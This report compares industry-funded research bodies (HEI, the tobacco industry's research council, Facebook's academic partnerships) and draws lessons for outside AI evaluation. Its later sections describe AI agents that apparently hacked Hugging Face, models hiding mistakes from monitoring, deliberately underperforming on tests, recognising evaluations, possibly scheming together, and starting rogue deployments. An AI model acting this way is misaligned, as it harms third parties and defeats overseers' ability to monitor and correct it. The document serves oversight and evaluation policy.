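Accounts differ on who asked HEI for the reanalysis. In *Health Effects of Particulate Matter*, his testimony to a Senate committee, HEI vice president O'Keefe (2002) said that Congress, EPA and industry were among those who had requested it. HEI said in a statement that Harvard and the Cancer Society had asked for it themselves because they wanted to address the public controversy. Milloy wrote that EPA had at first seen no purpose in a reanalysis. These accounts are compatible if the two institutions volunteered after outside pressure had made it hard to refuse.

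Harvard and the Cancer Society agreed to open their data to a team that others would choose. HEI's board appointed an expert panel led by Arthur Upton, a former director of the National Cancer Institute. The panel held a competition and selected a new group of investigators led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The investigators received the complete medical and pollution data and worked from 1998 to 2000. The public received their methods and results, but not the participants' records.

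*Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study*, by Krewski, Burnett and colleagues, had two parts. In the first, they audited a sample of the original data and tried to reproduce the published numbers. For the Harvard study, they compared about 250 questionnaires and a similar number of death certificates with the file the original researchers had analysed. They found 2 errors in 250 dates of death and 2 in 250 causes of death. The records of whether people had worked with dust or fumes were worse, with 14 discrepancies for dust and 15 for fumes in 249 questionnaires.

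They also found a programming mistake. In five of the six cities, the original software had stopped counting some participants too early, which lost about 1 percent of the follow-up time. Correcting it added 14 deaths and 928 person-years (one person followed for one year). None of this changed the conclusion, and the team reproduced almost all of the original figures, including the 26 percent difference.

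In the Cancer Society study, the original researchers calculated that people in the most polluted city were 1.17 times as likely to die during the study as those in the least polluted (uncertainty range 1.08 to 1.27). Krewski's team obtained 1.18 (1.09 to 1.26).

In the second part, the team tested whether something other than pollution, such as differences in medical care between cities, could explain the deaths. The association held, but the team's results complicated the earlier findings. The effect seemed larger among people with less education. It shrank, without disappearing, when the team allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities. Deaths were also associated with sulphur dioxide, which had not been central to either side's argument. HEI's review committee published its own commentary with the results.

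### How people received it

The car makers were still funding HEI in equal shares with EPA when O'Keefe testified two years later. This is weaker evidence of HEI's independence than it seems, because vehicles are not the only source of fine particles. Coal burning is a major source of sulphates, one of the types of particle in the dispute, and power companies were not among HEI's core funders. A result that cost power companies billions would not necessarily have turned the car makers against HEI.

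HEI's study of carbon monoxide in the late 1980s was closer to a direct test, because its subject was the industry's own product. According to HEI's *Annual Report 2024*, the study found signs of harm at levels below the legal limit, and manufacturers responded by developing better exhaust controls. HEI is not a neutral source on its own influence, but the industry's continued funding is a matter of record.

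Milloy argued that the reanalysis was bound to get the same answer because it used the same data and nearly the same methods. Nobody had measured how much pollution any individual breathed. The Cancer Society had used 70,000 volunteers to question their friends and neighbours, and nobody had verified the replies. The exercise data seemed unreliable to him because they showed no difference in death rates between people who exercised heavily and those who did not exercise at all.

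Much of this is fair, and HEI's report conceded the main point, that the reanalysis alone was "insufficient to identify a causal relation with mortality". But Milloy was asking for a different study. The reanalysis was a response to doubts about whether the original researchers had made serious errors and whether their conclusion depended on their choice of statistical model. Krewski's team answered those questions with the existing data.

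HEI could not solve the problem behind Milloy's phrase "secret science." Researchers outside the chosen team still could not see the data, so the result could persuade only people who already trusted how HEI chose and reviewed the team. In 1998, Congress had passed a law giving the public a right to request data from federally funded research used to support federal policy. Full disclosure would satisfy critics like Milloy, but it would betray the trust of the people whose medical records are in the files.

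The reanalysis also suited EPA, because it supported limits that the agency had already issued. HEI faced a harder test in 2002, when researchers at Johns Hopkins University discovered that a common statistics program had exaggerated their estimate in a large HEI-funded study linking daily deaths to particle pollution in 90 American cities. The correction roughly halved the estimate, from a 0.41 percent increase in deaths to 0.21 percent for every 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air. HEI convened its review panel, and O'Keefe described the error to the Senate committee before the panel had finished its work. By then EPA and its scientific advisers, who could have looked elsewhere because of the error, had already asked HEI to help review other teams' studies that had used the same program.

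HEI never fully overcame the complaint about speed. The reanalysis appeared three years after EPA issued the limits it was supposed to check. HEI's best answer is that regulators return to the same pollutants for decades, so they still use late evidence. In February 2024, EPA drew on HEI-funded studies of pollution at low levels when it tightened its annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre.

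### Is the funding still balanced?

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) says on its *HEI Sponsors* page that it "typically" receives balanced funding from EPA and the motor vehicle industry, but its accounts show that EPA's core grants have fallen well below the industry's contributions.

| Year to June | EPA core grants | Industry contributions | EPA contracts for energy research |
|---|---|---|---|
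| 2023 | $6.0 million | $5.3 million | $3.5 million |
| 2024 | $4.3 million | $5.3 million | $2.4 million |
| 2025 | $2.2 million | $5.3 million | $5.1 million |

In the latest year, EPA supplied about 30 percent of the combined total in the first two columns. The imbalance in the core programme may be smaller than this, because the industry figure may include oil companies that support HEI's separate energy programme. EPA remained HEI's largest funder overall because it also paid for much more energy research that year, but that money was for studies of oil and gas production, not for the core programme. HEI's net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million over the two years.

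The core grants had already dropped by more than a quarter in the year to June 2024, under the Biden administration, so the Trump administration's cuts to EPA do not explain the decline. Daly (2025), in *EPA eliminates research and development office as it begins thousands of layoffs*, reported the end of the agency's research office in July 2025, after HEI's financial year had closed.

EPA still funded HEI after closing the research office. In September 2025 its Office of Air and Radiation, which works on air quality standards, awarded HEI $15 million over five years, according to the government contract and grant tracker HigherGov. That averages $3 million a year, half of what EPA paid in the year to June 2023. If industry contributions stay the same, EPA will supply a little over a third of the core money. HEI was still operating normally in November 2026, when it invited applications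 for a research award for early-career scientists.

The size of the shares may matter less than what each funder wants. Balanced funding works because the funders have opposed interests, and EPA's interests have changed. The grant record lists "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs" among the goals that the award serves. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the agency also decided to stop counting the monetary value of better health when it sets air pollution limits. A regulator that gives less weight to health has less use for HEI's findings and less reason to object if the research starts to favour the industry. Returning to equal payments would not fix that. Nothing in HEI's recent record suggests that its findings have changed, and the board, the two committees and the publication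 rules are still in place. It is not yet clear how well they work when the funding is unequal.

### What AI institutions could copy

Separating commissioning from review would be the easiest part to copy. An AI evaluator often designs a test, runs it and writes the only public account of the result. Even an evaluator that is independent of the lab may be attached to its own method. Several evaluators could share a review committee that had no part in the work, had access to the same confidential material, and published its criticisms beside each report. This would cost far less than founding a new institute, though labs would have to let a few more people see their confidential material.

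The reanalysis offers a model for handling those secrets. Harvard and the Cancer Society kept their records confidential but gave up control over who examined them. Labs generally choose their own evaluators, but a lab could agree to open its training records to any qualified team that an intermediary selected by competition. The lab could still require security checks and prohibit publication of a short list of material. Readers would not have to wonder whether the lab had picked the most lenient team.

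HEI's success also depended partly on its subject. Outsiders can measure air pollution themselves, so mistakes in an HEI study tend to come out eventually, even if HEI's own review misses them. But if an embedded evaluator misreads a lab's training records, only the lab's staff and others the lab admits could notice. An AI intermediary would therefore need stricter internal review than HEI has.

Findings about a pollutant affect a whole industry. When HEI reported on carbon monoxide, every car maker faced the same problem and none was singled out. But a report that one lab's model deceives its users would hurt that lab and help its rivals. Labs that jointly fund an institute might tolerate research on risks they all share but resist research that ranks them.

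HEI has also had more time than AI evaluators have. Krewski's team spent about two years on existing data, whereas a lab may replace its best model within months. An intermediary could publish a quick evaluation before a release and the review committee's commentary later. The commentary would come too late to inform that release decision, but evaluators could use it to correct their methods before the next one.

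The 1977 law is the hardest thing to reproduce. While car makers were paying for HEI, Congress required them to prove to EPA that their products were safe, and EPA could ban those products. If a company had left HEI in 1985, it would still have had to satisfy EPA, but without its best source of evidence that EPA believed. No comparable obligation backs the White House Accord, so a lab that left a jointly funded institute could face less scrutiny.

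## How did tobacco and Facebook research partnerships lose or strain their credibility?

The car makers who funded HEI had a legal reason to want research their regulator would believe. Cigarette makers in the 1950s and Facebook in the late 2010s had no comparable obligation, and they largely set the terms of their own research partnerships. A US court found that the cigarette makers' Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) had taken part in a fraud. Facebook's two partnerships with academics were far more honest and produced useful research, but the company kept enough control to give critics reason to doubt the results.

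### The Council for Tobacco Research

In 1953 the heads of five American cigarette makers met to plan a response to public worry about smoking and health, and hired a public relations firm. Its head, John W. Hill, convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. The companies said that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer and that more research was needed, and they held this position for more than forty years.

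They created CTR, at first called the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, to fund that research. SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research* quotes CTR's public promise to give independent scientists grants with "complete scientific freedom". A Scientific Advisory Board would choose the scientists.

Some of this was true. Harmon McAllister, a biochemist who became scientific director of the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) in 1991, described how it awarded grants in his written testimony for the cigarette makers, Philip Morris USA's *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*. Board members rated each application, and he used their ratings to decide which grants to fund and for how much. One board member was president of the Michigan Cancer Foundation. McAllister had never worked for a tobacco company, but he had spent 21 years at CTR and was still its paid consultant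 when he testified.

CTR also ran "special projects", which bypassed the advisory board. As plaintiff, the US Department of Justice (2003) argued that lawyers recommended which projects to approve and that the companies accepted their recommendations. SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects*, a wiki article from a series funded by an anti-smoking foundation, adds that lawyers handled the projects so that attorney-client privilege would keep damaging results from the public. Many special projects in the 1980s concerned passive smoking. Frontline's *Science to Order* reproduces a budget entry of $855,000 for a way to measure people's exposure to tobacco smoke in the air.

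Outsiders learned about the lawyers' role through leaks and lawsuits. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) drew on confidential memoranda between industry lawyers, some from an anonymous source. The US government sued the companies in 1999, and after a nine-month trial, Kessler (2006) ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* that they had defrauded smokers for decades. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes her as saying that the lawyers "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake" and vetted scientific papers to protect the companies. She was describing the whole scheme, of which CTR was one part.

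In *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld most of Kessler's findings. The judges summarised evidence that the manufacturers had put their own executives on CTR's board. CTR and a sister organisation, the Tobacco Institute, had issued misleading press releases and funded special projects to produce favourable results and witnesses for lawsuits, while the companies acknowledged internally that smoking caused disease. The court ordered CTR dismissed from the case, but by then CTR existed only to wind up its affairs, and Kessler had forbidden the companies to re-create it.

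### Why real scientists and real grants did not help

The special projects did the most direct damage. The companies used one organisation to fund science, run publicity and prepare for litigation, and the advisory board's reputation lent credibility to all three. McAllister testified about CTR's disclosures of the special projects, but readers could not have learned from a label on a paper that a lawyer had chosen the study, or why. Once the memoranda became public, people had reason to suspect the ordinary grants as well.

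The ordinary grants also served the companies' purposes, because the companies could point to each one as proof that scientists still had to find out whether smoking was dangerous. A scientist could therefore do excellent work with CTR's money, publish all of it, and still help to mislead smokers.

A funder can also distort a field without changing anyone's results. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this industrial selection. Suppose twenty equally honest scientists study lung cancer, five working on smoking and fifteen on other causes. A cigarette maker funds only the fifteen. Ten years later, those fifteen have published more papers, won better posts and trained more students, and smoking looks like just one of many possible causes. Cigarette makers did promote research on asbestos, which does cause lung cancer. That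 research was useful, but it also drew attention away from cigarettes.

Peer review does little to stop funders from steering research away from certain subjects, because reviewers judge the applications they receive and rarely ask which subjects nobody has applied to study. The Health Effects Institute has some protection that the Council for Tobacco Research lacked. The Council's funders all wanted the same answer, whereas the Institute has a regulator with different interests that can suggest questions the car makers would prefer to avoid.

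### Social Science One

In April 2018, Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) announced a partnership meant to support independent research on social media and elections. The announcement came soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of users without their consent. Facebook's partner was Social Science One, which academics at Harvard and Stanford had set up to help researchers get the company's data, as Silicon Republic's *Facebook receives deadline to provide researchers with data* (2019) explains.

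The design avoided CTR's most obvious faults. A commission of academics stood between Facebook and the researchers. Charitable foundations funded the grants through the Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit that managed the applications. Facebook gave up any right to approve findings before publication and only had to provide the data. According to a summary from Stanford Law School, it promised a petabyte (a million gigabytes), including records of how people clicked on links to other websites.

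Sixteen months later, most of the data had not arrived. Reuters' *Researchers studying Facebook's impact on democracy threaten to quit* (2019) reported the foundations' complaint that the project's 83 scholars had received "only a portion of what they were told they could expect". Some scholars could not do their research at all. The foundations gave Facebook until 30 September 2019 to deliver the rest.

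In *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*, Nelson (2019) said the council would start winding the project down if Facebook missed the deadline for providing data. The council would still pay existing grants in full, whether or not the data ever came. This protected the scholars, but it also shows how weak the foundations' position was. They could threaten only to stop funding the project, and their money went to the researchers rather than to Facebook. If the project ended, Facebook would lose some good publicity but save itself a great deal of work.

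Facebook missed the deadline, and the foundations left. One of them, the Hewlett Foundation, blamed "technical and legal complexities". In December the project's advisers complained in Social Science One's *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* (2019) that academics still lacked adequate access after 18 months. Facebook had given them a reduced data set, which the advisers considered "extremely limited in scientific value", and access to CrowdTangle, a tool for following posts on public pages. Facebook and Social Science One decided to continue without the original funders.

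Nobody outside Facebook could establish why the data was late. The company told BuzzFeed News that it was worried about privacy, security and European data protection law, while an unnamed source told the outlet that Facebook feared what the researchers might find. Nathaniel Persily, the Stanford law professor who co-chaired Social Science One, said many academics were "deeply frustrated" but called the company's privacy objections "not frivolous". He had good grounds, since an academic had collected the data at the centre of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but a company that wanted to hide something would have raised the same objections.

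Facebook's main mistake was to promise the data before it knew how to release it legally and safely. The academics also erred by building a programme, with grants and deadlines, on a promise they could not enforce.

### The 2020 release and the missing users

In February 2020 Facebook released a large data set about links that people had shared. To protect privacy, it used differential privacy, which adds random noise to each count so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data. The noise hardly matters for a link that 40,000 people clicked on, but it can obscure the true figure for a link that only 40 did. Researchers could therefore study widely shared links with some confidence, but not rare ones or small groups of users.

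In 2021 researchers learned of a worse problem, unrelated to the noise. Facebook had left out close to half of the US users the data should have covered. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that researchers had already published several papers using the data by then. They see no sign that Facebook did this deliberately, but they point out that academics had no other source to check the figures against, so an error this large could go unnoticed for more than a year.

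Social Science One's independent funding and freedom to publish did not protect its researchers against faulty data, even when their analysis was accurate. An AI evaluator that works from a sample of a lab's monitoring records could have the same problem if the lab's software drops some of the records. An evaluator with access to the underlying system could at least compare the sample with the full set.

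### The US 2020 election study

In the spring of 2020 Facebook's researchers began a more ambitious project with academics led by Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. They planned 17 papers on how Facebook and Instagram affected the American election that year. Because Facebook took part directly, the academics could run experiments on the platforms. They paid some users to deactivate their accounts, gave others a feed in reverse chronological order, and removed reshared posts from the feeds of a third group. For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, they removed political advertisements for six weeks from the feeds of randomly chosen subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. They detected no effect on turnout, polarisation or political knowledge.

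Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the team's official observer. He attended about 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews, and read emails, drafts and the project's governing documents. He described the terms in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023).

Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. They controlled the research design, the interpretation of the results and the framing of each paper, and an outside academic was always the lead author. Meta could refuse anything that might endanger users' privacy or break the law. Meta also ruled out experiments that would have required new features, so the academics could switch existing parts of the platform on or off but could not test a better design.

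The academics in this study refused Meta's money to stay financially independent, and so gave up direct access to its raw data. Academics who work with a social media company often get that access by becoming temporary employees. In this study, the data stayed with Meta, and the academics checked code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen.

The researchers tried to make up for it with pre-registration, which means filing a public, dated plan of the hypotheses and analyses before seeing the results, so that they could not quietly drop an inconvenient analysis or change a hypothesis to fit the numbers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that one of the papers disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan, and that each is an opportunity to hide something. But the team was also being open by listing them. The stronger objection is that the plan bound only the researchers,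 so the company was still free to change the platform and did so.

### Independence by permission

Wagner wrote in *Science* in 2023, alongside the first papers, that the research was rigorous, transparent and ethical, and that it could not have happened without Meta's cooperation. But he did not want it to become a model for later projects, because the academics had "independence by permission". Some participants agreed, according to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023).

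Wagner saw Meta influence the project without overruling anyone. Meta's researchers expected the platform experiments to find small effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. Three of the first four papers reported such experiments, and many headlines suggested that Facebook had not done much harm to politics. Wagner also saw an innocent explanation for the order. Experiments are easier to analyse than a study that has to combine surveys, voter records and platform data, and leading journals like them. The academics agreed to the order, though they could have started with the paper that mapped the whole flow of information on Facebook, which its lead author needed for a tenure case. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists only six papers up to December 2024.

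The academics also depended on Meta's researchers to find out what data existed. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for network data, which records who follows whom, and understood that it could not have any. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team in the same project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. He noticed, however, that Meta's researchers freely offered advice on statistical methods.

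The academics had their own publicity team and persuaded Meta to hold back its statement on the papers until after publication. In it, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that there was little evidence that key features of its platforms "alone" caused harmful polarisation. Wagner replied that no serious researcher had claimed they were the only cause, and *Science* also objected to Clegg's interpretation. Meta stressed in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence", using that independence to support a conclusion that went further than theirs.

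Critics also questioned how the team decided which effects to count. If a study tests twenty effects at the usual 5 percent threshold, and none of them is real, it has about a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. The team therefore corrected for the number of tests. In the deactivation experiment, leaving Facebook seemed to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent. The p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect) was 0.015 before the correction, which would normally count as significant, and 0.076 after it, which would not. As Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out, Meta had used the uncorrected threshold in earlier research showing that its platform increased turnout. The correction was good practice, and the fault is that the earlier research was too lenient. But a reader who knows only the published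 results will think Facebook's benefits are better established than its harms.

### The emergency changes to the news feed

The most damaging dispute was about Facebook's actions during the experiments. One of the first papers, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), compared Facebook's usual ranking algorithm with a chronological feed. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platform and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes hardly changed.

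The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. After the November election, Facebook temporarily changed its algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. Other researchers later pointed out that the paper did not account for these changes. Readers could conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protected people from misinformation, even though the experiment had tested an unusually cautious version for part of the time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues count 63 temporary measures and compare them to fitting air filters to factories only while someone is measuring the pollution.

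They also call the measures secret, which is too strong, at least for the algorithm changes, because Facebook had publicly announced that it was changing its algorithm. But according to Courthouse News, Wagner told Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, that the researchers had not discussed the matter widely. Meta told Thorp that it had been forthcoming. The researchers replied in a letter to the journal, acknowledging that a different algorithm might have produced different results.

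Their reply is reasonable, but it leaves the central comparison in doubt. The finding about untrustworthy content is the most doubtful, because the emergency measures were designed to reduce such content. The finding about attitudes is weaker too, because the two feeds may have differed less than usual. The academics share some of the blame because they could have asked about the changes. But only Meta knew exactly what it had changed and when, and the project's published plans did not require it to tell the reviewers. Wagner's presence did not help either, because he could not learn about the changes by observing meetings where nobody mentioned them.

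### Questions, data and publication

| | Who chose the questions | Who held the data | Who could stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council for Tobacco Research | Scientists for ordinary grants; company lawyers for special projects | Researchers held their own results; the companies concealed their internal research | Company lawyers vetted some papers and could hide results behind legal privilege |
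| Social Science One | Academics, within the data Facebook offered | Facebook, which released part of it late and with noise | Nobody, though missing data prevented some studies |
| US 2020 election study | Academics, within the experiments Meta allowed | Meta | Meta, on privacy or legal grounds |

Researchers' publication rights improved a great deal between the tobacco case and the Facebook ones, but their control of the data improved much less. Meta could object to material in the 2020 study on privacy or legal grounds, but it does not seem to have used this power to suppress a finding. AI labs now hold similar power over evaluators' reports through redaction rights. In both Facebook partnerships, researchers could write what they liked about the information they had, and the problems came from missing information.

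Meta's newer partnership with the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, is more restrictive in one respect. Four selected teams get data about teenagers' use of Meta's platforms, but they may not ask what posts the teenagers saw. Bak-Coleman and colleagues observe that the teams therefore cannot study the kinds of content that Meta's internal research had found harmful, such as posts about body image. The journal has promised to publish whatever the teams find.

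AI labs and evaluators could write two of these lessons into their contracts. A lab could agree to tell evaluators about relevant records without being asked, because outsiders often don't know what to ask for. It could also agree to report every change to a model, its safeguards or its monitoring during an evaluation, and let the evaluator publish the list with the results. Labs update their systems constantly, often for good reasons, as Facebook did in November 2020. An evaluator that doesn't know about an update may describe a version of the system that the public never uses.

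## How much can an outside evaluator see, and who decides?

The academics in the 2020 election study could ask Meta only for data they already knew existed. AI evaluators have the same problem, and how serious it is depends on how much of a lab's systems and records they can see. Access has expanded quickly since 2024, from a finished model behind a public interface to a workspace in the lab's offices, but each time the lab has decided how much access to give.

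### From the public interface to the lab's own records

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model hides its mistakes from the lab's monitoring software. With an ordinary account, the evaluator can set tasks that the model will probably get wrong and count how often it admits the error. Auditors call this black-box access because they see only the model's inputs and outputs. One clear lie would prove that the model sometimes conceals mistakes, but even a thousand honest answers would be much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may recognise the test and the tasks may not resemble its work inside the lab. The evaluator also has to send its questions to the company, and evaluators have secrets too, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. For example, some test questions are useful only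 if they stay out of a model's training data.

An evaluator with access before release can report a problem while the lab can still delay the launch, provided there is enough time to find one. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveyed labs about their safety practices, that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. METR, one of those assessors, complained that its time with o3 was limited. In a short test, an evaluator can run prepared tasks but may not have time to investigate odd behaviour with a new experiment. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the model might have done better with more careful prompting.

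Some labs give outside evaluators a version of the model with fewer safeguards. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and evaluators cannot tell from a refusal whether the model could have complied. Testing the version with fewer safeguards shows them what an attacker could get after defeating the safeguards, but not how hard it would be to defeat them.

A lab may also share the model's reasoning traces. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and an evaluator who can read all of it may find the model planning to conceal a mistake. Much of what researchers know about models deliberately underperforming on tests comes from these traces, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS. IAPS also warns that competition may push labs towards models that do not reason in readable text. Evaluators could then learn little from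 a clean trace about what the model was doing.

In a 2024 paper, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that rigorous audits need white-box access, which lets evaluators look inside a model and study why it behaves as it does. Apollo Research contributed to the paper and summarised it in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). White-box access can include the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the numbers it computes while working) and permission to retrain it. An evaluator could, for instance, search the activations for signs that the model has recognised a test. Apollo Research (2026) considers white-box access more urgent now because of such evaluation awareness.

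Checkpoints from earlier in training would help the evaluator work out when the model started hiding its mistakes, and the training records might explain why. But nothing inside the model shows how well the lab's own procedures work.

For that, the evaluator needs the lab's documents and staff. According to METR, Anthropic gave it existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could use this material to check whether the lab's argument held together, but it still relied on Anthropic to choose the documents and answer accurately.

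*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators with employee-like access can compare what a lab tells them with what they observe, and follow up quickly when something looks wrong. They can also examine the systems the lab actually uses. A copy built for outsiders would soon be out of date because the lab changes its tools and permissions so often, and outsiders would struggle to verify it. One METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026 testing its monitoring of internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about.

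Even evaluators with employee-like access cannot examine records that nobody kept, and they have time to read only a small part of the rest.

### METR's pilot with four labs

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that combined several kinds of access. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents that the labs used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It assessed each company as a whole over one month, instead of waiting for a new model.

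Each lab gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing. The evaluators ran their own tests, wrote a private report for each lab, and asked the lab which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote one public report about all four labs. The labs saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, which METR considered a clear improvement on earlier contracts.

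METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust against the labs' efforts to stop it. The process could therefore produce a conclusion about the industry that labs had no reason to welcome, but it was much less suited to producing an unwelcome conclusion about a particular lab.

The main reason is that any participant could leave silently. Until a lab had approved non-public information for the report, it could withdraw for any reason, and METR would not disclose that it had taken part. Suppose six labs join such a review and the two with the weakest safeguards leave after reading their private reports. The public report would then describe four fairly careful labs, and readers would not know that two others had left. Nothing suggests that this happened in the pilot, but readers could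 not have found out if it had. The option to leave also gives a lab leverage in any dispute over what METR may disclose.

METR wrote with unusual frankness that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the silent exit and smaller decisions during the pilot. METR set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the labs.

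Some of this is ordinary caution, since any careful author drops a weak claim that does not matter. But nobody outside can tell whether METR would have dropped an equally weak claim that flattered a lab. METR stood by its conclusions and called for clearer disclosure standards in future assessments. The silent exit may have been a reasonable concession to get four competitors into an untried process. It would be harder to defend in a second round, which METR tentatively planned for late 2026.

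### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face incident, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating why the agents had attacked. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

OpenAI set the boundaries of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research (2026) gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. By agreement, the investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training, how far the agents had got into Hugging Face's systems, or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. These exclusions cover most of what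 a regulator would want to know. The list of exclusions comes from *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a blog post that is hostile to METR but draws on METR's own account of the work.

Ottenheimer also reports that the investigators had 285 transcripts on their first two visits, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion, and received the full set on the third. A sample selected this way can show how agents behaved during an attack, but not how common the behaviour was or what kinds of misconduct the search terms missed.

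The original plan allowed two days and did not include that visit. OpenAI invited the team back twice to deal with gaps in the data, according to a passage of the report quoted on the forum LessWrong. The invitations count in OpenAI's favour, but the investigators had to rely on them, whereas an accident investigator would normally have a right to return.

They also lacked access to the main model involved, so they could not question it or rerun the events, and Charnock and colleagues add that they could not directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. Because there was far too much material for three people to read, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. They acknowledged that their method would not have withstood deliberate deception by that model. One critic on LessWrong thought the method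 would fail completely if models really were scheming together. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to OpenAI's own staff if they rely on the same model to read the same records.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic also works with Accenture and with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, but gives them less access.

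OpenAI's agreements of 16 November follow a narrower principle, that each assessor gets what its evaluation needs. OpenAI described this access as "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use. Six Apollo Research staff will work within OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers.

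METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. METR will set its own priorities within that run. It has also provisionally agreed with OpenAI on another test of the company's monitoring. Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting what happens inside models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. The fourth assessor, Transluce, also works within an agreed scope.

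| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Agent transcripts, at first a selection | Dates and topics agreed in advance; no access to the main model |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, almost as Anthropic's risk assessors do | Anthropic can end the arrangement and require redactions |
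| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Four months, on the single subject of subversion |
| METR at OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | One training run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

A narrow scope has some advantages. Apollo's six people might learn more from four months on one subject than from looking around the company, and OpenAI can prepare the right data for them. But if METR notices a clue that leads to a different training run, it will need OpenAI's permission to follow it. Charnock and colleagues recommend instead that labs give evaluators any further information they ask for unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and that labs tell them the reason. The lab would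 still make the final decision, but evaluators could report a refusal.

The same authors want embedded assessments to run continuously, with extra investigations after a serious incident. They also discuss unannounced assessments, which evaluators could begin when they chose. An evaluator present only for an agreed four months cannot see what staff do afterwards.

### Access and evidence

Apollo Research makes the most detailed case for employee-equivalent access in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). The paper lists four claims that a lab must be able to make confidently before it can safely continue developing advanced AI: training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, strong tests find no tendency to subvert them, the model never attempted it during internal use, and somebody would notice if the model reasoned about doing it.

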